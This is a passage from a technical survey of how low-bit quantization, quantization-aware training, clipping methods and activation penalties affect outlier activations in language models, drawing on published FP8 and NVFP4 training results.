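Here $A_\ell$ is the error inherited from earlier modules, $B_\ell$ is the new error from rounding in the current module, and $C_\ell$ describes how the two interact. Inherited error dominated in nearly all cases. An outlier measure that predicts the error added in one layer may therefore be a poor predictor of the error that reaches the output.

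The ratio $A_\ell/R_{\ell-1}$ is the factor by which a module amplifies the relative error it receives. Over 20 successive modules, a factor of 1.1 per module increases the error less than sevenfold, while a factor of 1.3 increases it about 190-fold. Amplification in the linear layers was highest in models trained with Muon and lowest in those trained with AdamW and Shampoo. This was mainly because the error in the low-amplification models, especially those trained with AdamW, pointed less toward the directions that the weight matrices amplify most.

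These results appear to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose Muon models without the other changes did much better in 4 bits than their Adam model when both used a Hadamard transform. SOAP also greatly improved INT8 performance for He and colleagues, but gave the lowest W4A4 accuracy at 760 million parameters for Vlassis and colleagues. The architecture may explain part of the difference. Vlassis and colleagues used a recent design that normalizes queries and keys, and their AdamW models kept much of their accuracy in 4 bits. Park and colleagues' Adam model had extreme outliers and failed completely. Reducing extreme outliers can prevent this failure, but once outliers are moderate, how much the model amplifies errors may matter more.

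### Inferring a rounding penalty from outliers

Optimizers, normalization and the residual path can largely determine whether a model has outliers, even when it is trained without INT8 or INT4 rounding. A model trained with such rounding could therefore lack outliers for reasons other than the rounding. It could also have outliers even if rounding penalized them, because Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes could outweigh the penalty.

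A more informative experiment would train the same architecture with and without low-bit rounding, keeping the data, optimizer and learning rate the same. Even then, rounding and Adam would usually act on the same coordinates. The shared rotation that Elhage and colleagues used suggests a way to separate their effects. With a fixed rotation between the blocks and the residual stream, an experimenter can round the stream on its own axes while Adam acts on the axes of the blocks. In an ordinary floating-point model with this rotation, the stream's axes show no sign of being special. If activations peak on those axes or spread unusually evenly across them once the experimenter adds coarse rounding, the rounding probably made the axes special.

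## Quantization-aware training and what it does to large activations

When a model trains in 16-bit arithmetic, its loss does not reflect the errors that 4-bit rounding would later cause. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding in the forward pass, so those errors affect the loss. But training updates the weights using gradients, and rounding has no useful gradient, so engineers substitute another rule for computing one. The effect of training on a large activation depends on that rule.

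### One training step

Suppose an INT4 quantizer sits at the input of a weight matrix. It clips each activation to a limit $c$, divides by the step $s$, rounds to a whole number and multiplies by $s$ again:

$$\hat{x}_i = s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{\text{clip}(x_i,\,-c,\,c)}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{c}{7}.$$

The weight matrix multiplies the rounded activations $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$, so the loss reflects the rounding. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* that training usually still runs in floating point and only simulates the low-precision format. Methods that also round the weights keep full-precision copies of them, because most updates are too small to move a rounded weight to the next level.

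The backward pass has to carry the gradient of the loss $L$ back through the rounding function. That function is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps, so its true derivative is almost always zero and would block all learning through the quantizer. The straight-through estimator treats rounding as the identity instead:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \begin{cases} \partial L/\partial \hat{x}_i & \text{if } |x_i| < c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

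*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) describes this rule as a heuristic that works well in practice. The table shows one step for three activations, with $c = 3.5$, $s = 0.5$ and made-up gradients.

| Stage | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| After clipping | 3.5 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Divided by the step | 7 | 3.4 | −1.2 |
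| Rounded | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| Rescaled | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient at the quantizer's output | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient at its input | 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

### The gradient at a large activation

The activation of 8 lies beyond the limit, so it receives no gradient through the quantizer. An activation of 800 would give the same output and the same zero gradient. Inside the limit, the gradient passes through unchanged, with no extra term that grows with the activation's size. The straight-through rule by itself therefore doesn't push large activations down.

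Training can still change a clipped activation because quantizers usually sit at the inputs of weight matrices, while the residual stream carries an unrounded copy forward and gradients flow back along that path. But those gradients don't reflect this quantizer's rounding error.

The situation is different when the largest absolute value $m$ in the group sets the scale, so that $s = m/7$. Nothing is clipped, and $m$ affects the rounding of every other activation. If the software treats $s$ as a constant in the backward pass, the gradient misses this effect. If it differentiates through $s$, the straight-through rule gives

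$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial s} = \text{round}(x_i/s) - \frac{x_i}{s} = \frac{e_i}{s},$$

where $e_i = \hat{x}_i - x_i$ is the rounding error. The loss then has an additional gradient with respect to $m$:

$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_i}\,\frac{e_i}{s} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_i}\,e_i.$$

When the rounding errors tend to raise the loss, this sum is positive, so gradient descent shrinks the largest activation. Two training programs with identical forward passes can therefore put different pressure on the same outlier.

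### The loss that rounding noise adds

A second-order expansion shows how strong this pressure is. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the unrounded activations and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. For small errors,

$$L(x+e) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i e_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,e_i e_j.$$

If the errors are independent, average zero and have the usual variance of $s^2/12$, the linear term vanishes on average and only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

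$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+e)] - L(x) \approx \frac{s^2}{24}\sum_i H_{ii} = \frac{m^2}{1176}\sum_i H_{ii}.$$

The last expression applies when the largest activation sets an INT4 scale. Doubling $m$ then quadruples the added loss if the curvature stays the same. The sum of the $H_{ii}$ doesn't change under rotation, so the choice of axes affects the added loss only by changing $m$.

Differentiating this estimate with respect to $m$ gives $\frac{m}{588}\sum_i H_{ii}$. The additional gradient from the previous subsection has the same average, because the gradient at the rounded values is approximately $g + He$. Differentiating through the scale therefore puts about the right pressure on the largest activation. Treating the scale as constant omits this pressure.

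With a separate limit $c$, the rounding term contains $c^2$ instead of $m^2$ and no longer depends on the largest activation. That activation affects the loss through clipping instead. Clipping $x_i$ to $c$ changes the loss by about

$$-g_i\,(x_i-c) + \tfrac12 H_{ii}\,(x_i-c)^2.$$

This is a systematic shift in one direction, which can help or hurt, whereas rounding noise averages out to first order.

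A network can also lower the added loss by reducing the curvature. For a linear layer with target output $t$ and squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert W(x+e)-t\rVert^2 = \lVert Wx-t\rVert^2 + \frac{s^2}{12}\lVert W\rVert_F^2.$$

In quantization-aware training, rounding noise acts as a penalty on the weights that multiply the activations. This training can therefore make a model less sensitive to rounding while its activations stay as large as before, so good 4-bit accuracy is not evidence that the outliers have shrunk.

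### Learned clipping limits

A good clipping limit differs from layer to layer, so engineers often let training choose it. *PACT* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does this for image networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero but leaves positive ones unbounded. PACT clips each layer's activations at a learned limit $\alpha$. Under the straight-through rule, the gradient of a rounded activation with respect to $\alpha$ is 1 if the activation exceeds $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise.

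Only clipped activations can therefore move the limit $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ would give the unclipped activations a finer grid, but the gradient does not reflect this benefit, so Choi and colleagues add a penalty on $\alpha^2$ to the loss. In one image classifier, limits that started at 10 fell to much smaller values under this penalty. That run used full precision, so rounding cannot have caused the fall.

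The PACT paper also tests how the clipping limit affects the loss in a trained network that reads house numbers, varying the limit one layer at a time with everything else fixed. Without rounding, the loss settled at a low value for many layers as the limit rose. With rounding, the loss increased with the limit for most layers. The gradient does not account for this increase, so PACT's limits respond to it only through the added penalty.

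Esser, McKinstry and colleagues (2019), in *Learned Step Size Quantization*, a method known as LSQ, brought rounding error into the gradient. They learn the step $s$ and differentiate the whole quantizer with respect to it. Inside the range, the derivative is $\text{round}(x_i/s) - x_i/s$, and at the upper limit it is the number of the top level. For the three activations in the table, the derivatives are 7, −0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each by its gradient and adding gives

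$$0.2\times7 + (-0.1)\times(-0.4) + 0.3\times0.2 = 1.5.$$

The total is positive, so gradient descent makes the step smaller, which lowers the limit. If the gradient at the clipped activation were −0.2, the total would be −1.3 and the limit would rise. A clipped activation has a weight of 7 in this sum, and any other activation has a weight of at most 0.5, so a few outliers can determine whether the limit rises or falls.

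Both methods adjust the limit during training in response to the activations. A lower limit protects ordinary activations from an outlier but does not make the outlier smaller.

### A language model with 4-bit activations

Nrusimha and colleagues applied learned limits to language models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. Each quantizer's lower and upper limits started at −4 and 4 unless the layer's input was already bounded. The gradient of each limit included rounding errors, as in LSQ. They rounded only the activations during training and kept the weights in 16 bits until it ended.

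Nrusimha and colleagues also tested a penalty that adds a small multiple of the per-token kurtosis of a layer's outputs to the loss. In another control, called clamping, they trained with clipping but no rounding. To give clamping the best chance, they used the clipping limits learned in the quantization-aware run.

The table gives perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. In the second column, weights have 16 bits, and activations have 4 bits in the quantization-aware models and 16 in the others. The last two columns give results after rounding the weights, either to the nearest level or with GPTQ.

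| Training | 16-bit weights | W4A4, nearest level | W4A4, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.57 | 11,855 | 113,233 |
| Clamping only | 23.73 | 423 | 378 |
| Kurtosis penalty only | 23.72 | 8,140 | 8,720 |
| Quantization-aware | 24.30 | 27.76 | 25.32 |
| Quantization-aware with kurtosis penalty | 24.10 | 24.90 | 24.57 |

With weights and activations quantized to 4 bits (W4A4), the ordinary model is useless, while the best version's perplexity is only 4% higher than the ordinary model's at 16 bits. Most of the improvement came from training with rounding, since the kurtosis penalty alone left perplexity above 8,000.

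Clamping helps separate the effect of clipping from that of rounding. It barely changed 16-bit perplexity, so the model did not depend on matrix inputs beyond the limits. Rounding the clamped inputs still raised perplexity to 423. With limits of −4 and 4, a 4-bit grid has steps of about 0.53, so all values between −0.27 and 0.27 become zero. A model trained without rounding can encode useful differences in that interval, and its loss does not penalize this. The quantization-aware model was trained with rounding, so it had to learn not to rely on those differences.

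The comparison is imperfect because the clamped model's limits were fixed from the start, while the other model's limits moved during training. Still, the gap between 423 and 27.76 is strong evidence that the model adapted to rounding itself. We can't tell from it whether rounding made any activation smaller. Nrusimha and colleagues report that quantization-aware training kept the number of outlier channels under control, but those runs combined rounding with learned limits.

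These limits started lower than the 10 and 100 at which training diverged for Qiu and colleagues. The outcomes probably differed because of where each group clipped. Qiu and colleagues clipped the residual stream, where a large value can rescale the others during normalization. Nrusimha and colleagues clipped the inputs to the matrices, which for attention and the MLP's first matrix come after normalization. An outlier in the stream could therefore still rescale the other values before the clipping.

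### How the difficulty moves into the weights

Without the kurtosis penalty, quantization-aware training produced a model that handled 4-bit activations well, but it also made the weights harder to round. Rounding them to the nearest level raised perplexity from 24.30 to 27.76.

What matters to a layer's output is the product of an activation and a weight. Suppose an outlier channel has an activation of 40 and a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 4 to an output. If a quantizer clips the activation to 4, the model can restore the contribution by raising the weight to 1. But the other weights for that output share a scale with this one:

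| | Outlier channel | Other channels |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 0.1 | 0.07, −0.06, 0.04 |
| After INT4 rounding | 0.1 | 0.071, −0.057, 0.043 |
| Weights after the change | 1 | 0.07, −0.06, 0.04 |
| After INT4 rounding | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

SmoothQuant deliberately makes the same exchange in a trained model. Here it results from gradient descent, and the training loss does not penalize it because the weights have not yet been rounded.

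Large values can move into parameters even without quantization. When Qiu and colleagues gave a model learned multipliers before normalization, outliers in the residual stream surged during the first 10% of training and then faded. One multiplier grew to 7.19. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model relied on large activations until the multipliers were large enough to replace them. A fall in peak activation during quantization-aware training can likewise mean that the large value has moved into a weight.

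Nrusimha and colleagues tried penalizing large weights directly, through the weights' kurtosis and their largest absolute value, but training became unstable unless the penalties were too weak to have much effect. Rounding the weights during training also gave much worse models.

The penalty on a layer's outputs worked better. Unusually large weights on an input channel tend to produce outliers in the output, which raise its kurtosis. Shrinking the activations and enlarging the weights to match leaves their product unchanged, so a penalty on the output is harder to avoid this way. Rounding the weights to the nearest level raised perplexity by 3% with the penalty and 14% without it. The benefit was larger with 3-bit weights, where perplexity was 30.46 with the penalty and 46.47 without it. In models with 300 million parameters, the benefit at 4 bits was smaller (31.73 with the penalty and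 32.55 without it).

### Fine-tuning a finished model

Most available models were trained without low-bit rounding, so adding it afterwards would be convenient. This works for some image networks. Esser and colleagues started from trained full-precision networks. Their 4-bit ResNet-18 reached 71.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, compared with 70.5% in full precision.

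Nrusimha and colleagues had less success with a language model. They fine-tuned their ordinary 300-million-parameter model with quantization for 1 billion tokens. Even after an extensive search for good settings, its W4A4 perplexity was 16% worse than the 16-bit model's, and longer fine-tuning did not help. Models of the same size trained with quantization from the start were only 5–7% worse when GPTQ rounded their weights.

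The fine-tuned models could not learn to clip their outliers without losing accuracy. Suppose a trained model has an outlier of 60 in a matrix input. A clipping limit of 4 removes most of a value that the model's weights depend on. A limit of 60 preserves the outlier but makes the quantization step 8, so ordinary activations between −4 and 4 all become zero. To avoid both errors, the model would have to reorganize its weights, but a clipped outlier receives no gradient through the quantizer to guide the change. Outlier channels appear early in training, so a model that trains with limits from the start can avoid becoming dependent on outliers.

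*Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023) reports a similar problem with applying LSQ to transformers. Cutting off outliers seriously harms accuracy, and the harm is greater in fine-tuning because a pretrained model contains more outliers than a randomly initialized one. The paper attributes the harm to transformers storing information in these outliers, although much of their value may be the constant offset described earlier.

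### Penalties on activations and singular values

Explicit penalties reach the large activations that the straight-through rule leaves alone. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, add the average fourth power of the activations in the residual stream to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + 0.01\cdot\text{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{|x_i|}{3}\right)^4\right].$$

An activation of 1.5 contributes about 0.06 to the average in brackets, an activation of 3 contributes 1, and an activation of 30 contributes 10,000. The gradient grows with the cube of the activation, so it is strongest for the largest activations, whose gradient would be zero under clipping.

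In a GPT-2 language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, activations peaked at 32,889 during training without the penalty and at 19 with it. The penalty also lowered 16-bit perplexity from 13.84 to 12.39. After training, Liang and colleagues rounded weights and activations to INT8 with one scale per tensor, which gave a perplexity of 1,873 for the ordinary model and 13.09 for the penalized one. The 16-bit model's activations shrank without any low-bit rounding during training. Liang and colleagues also use the penalty to stabilize training in 8-bit floating point, which the next section covers. Smaller peaks do not guarantee better 4-bit accuracy, as the comparison with Colinearity Decay in ViT-B showed.

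The sum of fourth powers depends on the choice of axes. For the vector (14, 0.9, 0.9, −0.9) from the earlier worked example, it is about 38,400, and a Hadamard transform lowers it to about 10,300. The penalty therefore discourages strong features on single coordinates, as a shared integer scale does. But it also falls when all activations shrink in proportion, which would not reduce relative rounding error. A kurtosis penalty depends only on the shape of the distribution, not its overall size.

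Another approach is to penalize the part of a weight matrix that creates the outlier. Any matrix splits into components that each detect one input direction $v_r$, multiply by a singular value $\sigma_r$ and write to one output direction $u_r$. The output on coordinate $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_r \sigma_r\,u_{ir}\,(v_r\cdot x).$$

Liang and colleagues traced an activation of 880 in an image model to the largest singular value of one MLP matrix. Using only that singular component, followed by the MLP's nonlinearity, they predicted a value of 884.

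*S²D* (Selective Spectral Decay; Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) targets such components during fine-tuning by penalizing the sum of their cubed singular values, $\sum_r \sigma_r^3$. This penalty pulls on a singular value of 10 a hundred times as hard as on a value of 1, compared with ten times as hard for ordinary weight decay. The method applies the penalty only in layers where at most three components account for 95% of the largest activation, and only to those components.

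Tests of the method used SigLIP2, an image encoder trained on images paired with text. The maxima below come from the first MLP matrix in each of two layers.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With spectral decay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation, layer 5 | 176 | 60 |
| Largest activation, layer 9 | 1,166 | 615 |
| Largest singular value, layer 5 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Largest singular value, layer 9 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
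| ImageNet accuracy, 16-bit | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet accuracy, W4A4 | 65.6% | 73.0% |

The W4A4 results come from ERQ, a post-training method for vision transformers. With another method, PTQ4ViT, both versions scored below 5% at W4A4, so smaller outliers did not fix whatever else made that quantizer fail.

Chavan and colleagues then combined the penalty with quantization-aware training, using straight-through gradients and one activation scale per tensor. Compared with ten epochs of quantization-aware training alone, adding the penalty raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points with 3-bit weights and 3.9 points with 4-bit weights.

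Unlike the fourth-power penalty, spectral decay does not depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating a matrix's output leaves its singular values unchanged, so the penalty is the same whether a strong component writes to one coordinate or to a thousand. Spectral decay can shrink an outlier but does not encourage spreading it across coordinates.

### Rounding without learned limits

Isolating the effect of rounding requires quantization-aware training without learned limits or added penalties. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, with 268 quantization-aware runs on language models of 74 to 595 million parameters, trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens. For groups of fewer than 256 numbers, they set the scale from the largest absolute value in the group. A little clipping remained because their INT4 formula maps that value to 8, while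 the positive levels stop at 7.

In a 595-million-parameter model with groups of 128, W4A4 training reduced kurtosis at the inputs of all four types of weight matrix. Chen and colleagues judged that three of the four needed no further treatment. At the fourth, which writes the MLP's output to the residual stream, kurtosis fell only from 123 to 89. These models use SwiGLU, an MLP that multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so two moderately large values can produce a very large one. Nrusimha and colleagues studied MLPs without this multiplication and found no outlier channels at the input to the same matrix.

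This is the best evidence in these experiments that low-bit rounding can reduce heavy tails without a learned limit or a penalty. The runs rounded both weights and activations, so either could have contributed. The network also changed in more than its kurtosis. Chen and colleagues note that switching off rounding after training does not restore the performance of an unquantized model and can make the model worse.

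They summarized the cost of rounding in a formula for the loss it adds, compared with 16-bit training:

$$\delta = 0.158\;\frac{D^{0.0745}\,(\log_2 G)^{0.778}}{N^{0.219}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $G$ the number of values that share a scale. For 595 million parameters, 100 billion tokens and groups of 128, it gives an added loss of about 0.06. Larger models lose less, while longer training and larger groups increase the loss.

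In separate runs that rounded only the weights or only the activations, the activations caused more of the loss at every model size and training length tested. The loss from rounding activations also depended far more on group size, with an exponent on $\log_2 G$ of 0.98 compared with 0.35 for weights. One would expect this if outliers were responsible, since each outlier affects more values in a larger group.

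The input to the MLP's last matrix caused much of this problem. When Chen and colleagues used 8 bits for that input and 4 for everything else, the added loss fell by 20.5% with groups of 32 and by 42.9% with groups of 256. The activation exponent dropped to 0.45. Training with rounding throughout had therefore not removed these models' most harmful outliers.

Learned clipping limits gave a clear advantage only when large groups of values shared a scale. When a whole tensor shared one scale, set by its largest value, a 145-million-parameter model lost 0.24 compared with 16-bit training, and learned clipping recovered part of that. With small groups, clipping gained little because each peak affected few other values.

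The pattern in kurtosis may be related to the choice of basis. Kurtosis stayed high at the MLP's last matrix, whose input follows a nonlinear step that fixes the axes. At the other three locations, the network could rotate its activations, at least within each attention head, and compensate in the neighbouring matrices. Rounding may have led it to spread outliers over more coordinates there. But the outliers may instead have shrunk, and SwiGLU's multiplication would keep kurtosis high at the last matrix in either case. Since much of an outlier is a constant offset, the length of the average activation vector could distinguish these explanations. It would fall if the outliers had shrunk but not if they had spread out.

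## Pretraining and releasing models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

The quantization-aware training described above only simulated low precision, in language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Developers now pretrain far larger models with real 8-bit and 4-bit matrix multiplications, mainly to save time and memory. Rounding errors affect these models throughout training, over hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens. If these errors lead networks to develop smaller activations, these runs are a good place to look for the effect.

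### The cost of large activations in FP8

*Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) describes the two standard variants of FP8, or 8-bit floating point. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and suits weights and activations. E5M2 has a wider range but less precision, and suits gradients.

E4M3 can represent magnitudes up to 448. Between about 0.016 and 448, its rounding error is at most about 6% of the number. Below 0.016 the relative error grows, and magnitudes under about 0.001 round to zero, which is called underflow.

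Sharing a scale therefore loses much less precision in FP8 than in an integer format. Suppose the scale maps the largest activation in a tensor to 448. Another activation rounds to zero only if it is about 459,000 times smaller than that peak, compared with 254 times smaller in INT8. It keeps its full relative precision unless it is more than about 29,000 times smaller. Doubling an ordinary outlier thus has almost no effect on the precision of the other activations. Within this range FP8 behaves much like the ideal floating-point format discussed earlier, so it also puts little pressure on a network to favour some axes over others.

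Overflow, which occurs when a scaled value exceeds 448, is often the greater danger. The risk depends on how the software chooses the scale. Just-in-time scaling measures the current maximum first, which requires an extra pass through the data. Delayed scaling avoids that pass by using maxima from previous training steps. If recent activations peaked at 10, the software maps 10 to 448. A sudden activation of 100 would then map to 4,480, and software that clips out-of-range values would store it as 10. A channel that peaks at 100 in every step causes no such error, so delayed scaling penalizes sudden increases in activations more than large size itself.

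### SwiGLU outliers late in training

Fishman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture in FP8, using delayed scaling. Its loss followed that of a BF16 (bfloat16) run for about 200 billion tokens and then diverged. Earlier FP8 studies had stopped at 100 billion tokens, too soon to encounter the problem.

They traced the divergence to SwiGLU, the multiplication inside the MLP. Each SwiGLU neuron has two weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and computes

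$$(w_1\cdot x)\,(w_2\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_2\cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If both dot products are 10, the output is about 100, and doubling the input raises it to about 400. The output can become especially large when $w_1$ and $w_2$ point in the same or opposite directions, because the same input then makes both products large.

Fishman and colleagues argue that weight decay causes this alignment. Let $\delta_n$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output on example $n$, and $\mu$ the strength of the weight decay. If $w_2\cdot x_n$ is far enough from zero that $\sigma$ is almost flat, setting the gradients for both weight vectors to zero gives

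$$w_1 = Aw_2, \qquad w_2 = Aw_1, \qquad A = -\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_n \delta_n\,\sigma(w_2\cdot x_n)\,x_nx_n^\top.$$

The two equations alone do not imply the paper's conclusion that $w_1 = w_2$ or $w_1 = -w_2$. For example, if $A$ keeps the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy both equations. The theorem needs a further condition to exclude such cases.

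The measurements are more convincing. In a channel with outliers, the correlation between $w_1$ and $w_2$ was low early in training and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, as did the lengths of both vectors. The loss began to diverge at about the same point. When Fishman and colleagues left only the SwiGLU output in BF16, training converged. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, they add that this result rules out normalization and attention as causes of the instability.

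The fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, keeps this output in FP8 but gives each channel its own scale. It multiplies channel $i$ by a factor $s_i$ based on the channel's current maximum, rounds the result, and then divides by $s_i$. Engineers can fold these factors into the neighbouring weights for inference. With this change and an FP8 version of the optimizer's running averages, the 7-billion-parameter model matched BF16 results and trained up to 34% faster.

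The proposed mechanism doesn't depend on rounding, so it should also produce large activations in BF16, where they do less harm. In FP8, the outliers grew until the run failed, and training did not suppress them in time. Smooth-SwiGLU then removed most of the pressure to suppress them, because a large channel no longer shares its scale with the others.

### Other ways to keep activations in range

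Late failures can also occur when a model switches to FP8 partway through training. *Apertus* (2025) switched its 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. The loss immediately rose by about 0.01 and then stayed stable for 300 billion tokens. It later rose much more, and training returned to higher precision.

Liang and colleagues tried to prevent such failures with TWEO, the fourth-power penalty on activations described earlier. They tested it in a deliberately harsh FP8 setting, with one delayed scale per tensor and FP8 even in the normalization layers and output head. They report the following perplexities for GPT-2 models.

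| Parameters | Ordinary, BF16 | Ordinary, FP8 | TWEO, BF16 | TWEO, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 20.04 | 169.81 | 18.68 | 19.26 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.84 | 93.28 | 12.39 | 12.58 |
| 7 billion | – | 67.12 | – | 12.02 |

The penalty kept activations at about 20 or below at every size. Without the penalty, FP8 training collapsed, although gentler FP8 methods can train large models without it. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model. Its developers gave each group of 128 activations its own scale and normalized queries and keys to stop outliers from spreading between layers. Over 900 billion tokens, the model's loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a BF16 run.

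Other groups change the network's arithmetic. *μnit Scaling* (2025) builds fixed scale factors into the hidden layers so that their values fit FP8 without measuring their maxima. A 13-billion-parameter model with this design trained successfully in FP8, while a standard model of the same size failed to converge. *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU with a function that limits the growth of large outputs, and reports competitive results. In all these cases, engineers solved the range problem rather than leaving it to training.

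### Pretraining in NVFP4

Peak values matter more in FP4 than in FP8 because FP4 has a narrower range. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format limits their effect by dividing each tensor into blocks of 16 numbers and giving each block its own scale, stored in FP8. A second scale, stored in FP32, covers the whole tensor. An outlier therefore reduces the precision of only the other 15 numbers in its block, as long as the block scales stay within the FP8 range.

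*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA researchers trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model combines attention and MLPs with Mamba-2 layers, which summarize earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Training each linear layer requires three matrix multiplications, which compute its output, the gradient of its input activations and the gradient of its weights. Most of these multiplications take NVFP4 inputs, but many other parts of the model stay in higher precision.

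| Part of the training run | Format | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and weights in the forward pass of most linear layers | NVFP4 | Rounding to the nearest level |
| Gradients entering those layers' multiplications | NVFP4 | Stochastic rounding |
| Activations and gradients used to compute weight gradients | NVFP4 | Hadamard transform of size 16 first |
| Linear layers in the first two and last eight of 62 blocks | BF16 | – |
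| Embeddings, output head, attention scores, normalization and nonlinear steps | BF16 or FP32 | – |
| Main copy of the weights and optimizer state | FP32 | – |

The BF16 blocks contain 16% of the linear layers. When the researchers quantized every linear layer, training diverged, mainly because of the last few.

Stochastic rounding moves a number randomly to one of the two nearest levels, with probabilities that make the average correct. Suppose many gradients equal 0.2 and the nearest levels are 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding turns them all into 0, while stochastic rounding turns 40% of them into 0.5 and the rest into 0, so they still average 0.2. It also adds noise. With levels evenly spaced $s$ apart, the mean squared error doubles from $s^2/12$ to $s^2/6$. The researchers found stochastic rounding essential for gradients, where small biases can accumulate over many steps, but harmful in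 the forward pass.

The Hadamard transform also has a narrower role than its name might suggest. The gradient of the weight from channel $m$ to output $n$ is a sum over tokens,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{nm}} = \sum_t g_{tn}\,x_{tm},$$

where $g_{tn}$ is the gradient at output $n$ for token $t$. The transform acts along the dimension of the sum, so it mixes one channel's values at 16 tokens and never mixes different channels. In the forward pass, the activations enter on their original axes, without any rotation. A peak on one coordinate therefore still makes its block less precise.

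This means rounding can penalize peaks, but the gradient does not fully reflect the penalty. In the backward pass, the gradient for the activations is the transpose of the rounded weight matrix times the gradient of the output. It has no term for how a block's largest value affects the block's scale. As the previous section showed, leaving out this term removes direct pressure on the peak.

The loss of the NVFP4 run stayed within 1% of the FP8 run's for most of training. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% in the last fifth, when the learning rate fell. Switching to BF16 for that phase can reduce the gap. Scores on most tests were similar. Both runs scored 62.6% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and on the programming test HumanEval+ the NVFP4 run scored 57.4% and the FP8 run 59.9%.

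The researchers also compared block formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Its loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4, which has larger blocks and less precise scales. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4. It is uncertain whether such gaps stay small in larger models. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) reports a gap that grew with model size even with Smooth-SwiGLU and stochastic rounding, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) leaves the question open for the largest production runs.

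### Peak activations in matched runs

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, come closest to comparing runs that differ only in number format. They trained models in BF16 and NVFP4 with the same hyperparameters. The models included a 1.3-billion-parameter model with gated linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a running summary of earlier tokens, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary attention.

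They also tested a correction called Hot-Channel Patch, which finds the channels with the largest rounding errors and cancels most of the error they cause in each matrix product. When they trained the linear-attention model on 60 billion tokens, NVFP4 raised the loss by 0.94% over BF16. The patch and a few further exemptions from FP4 reduced the increase to 0.59%.

The largest activations were smaller in plain NVFP4 than in BF16, and the patch brought them closer to the BF16 values, which suggests that rounding error caused the reduction. Dong and colleagues think clipping and underflow are the likely cause, in which case the network need not have learned to produce smaller activations. When small inputs round to zero, the sums computed from them can shrink immediately, even if the weights stay the same. Running the NVFP4-trained weights in BF16 would show whether the reduction was learned,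 because a direct effect of rounding would disappear.

Other measurements were mixed. The sum of squares that Dong and colleagues tracked for each projection fell under NVFP4 in the linear-attention model's MLP, but grew explosively in one of the Qwen3 model's MLP projections.

One result suggests that precision affects what the network learns. Removing stochastic rounding or the Hadamard transform raised the ratio of the largest activation to the third-largest by 40–60%. Both methods act only in the backward pass, so they can affect activations only by changing the weights. However, this is a response to errors in the gradients, so it does not show that the network reduces peaks because they make activations harder to round.

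Outliers still lined up with coordinates when Dong and colleagues trained in FP4. The largest values moved from channel to channel until about step 5,400, then settled in a few fixed channels. Eventually, 5–8% of the channels accounted for over 60% of the rounding error. Dong and colleagues used AdamW, whose bias toward the coordinate axes may have outweighed any pressure from FP4.

Dong and colleagues also report that the vectors in the output head overlapped less in the NVFP4 model than in the BF16 model. They suggest that coarse rounding pushes features toward more nearly perpendicular directions. Rotation does not change the angles between vectors, so perpendicular features can point in any direction relative to the coordinate axes, and the smaller overlap is not evidence about the basis.

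The runs may not be perfectly matched, either. In a 340-million-parameter model of another type, average test accuracy was 39.5% with BF16 and 53.2% with NVFP4. Rounding is unlikely to raise accuracy by 14 points, so something else probably differed between those two runs.

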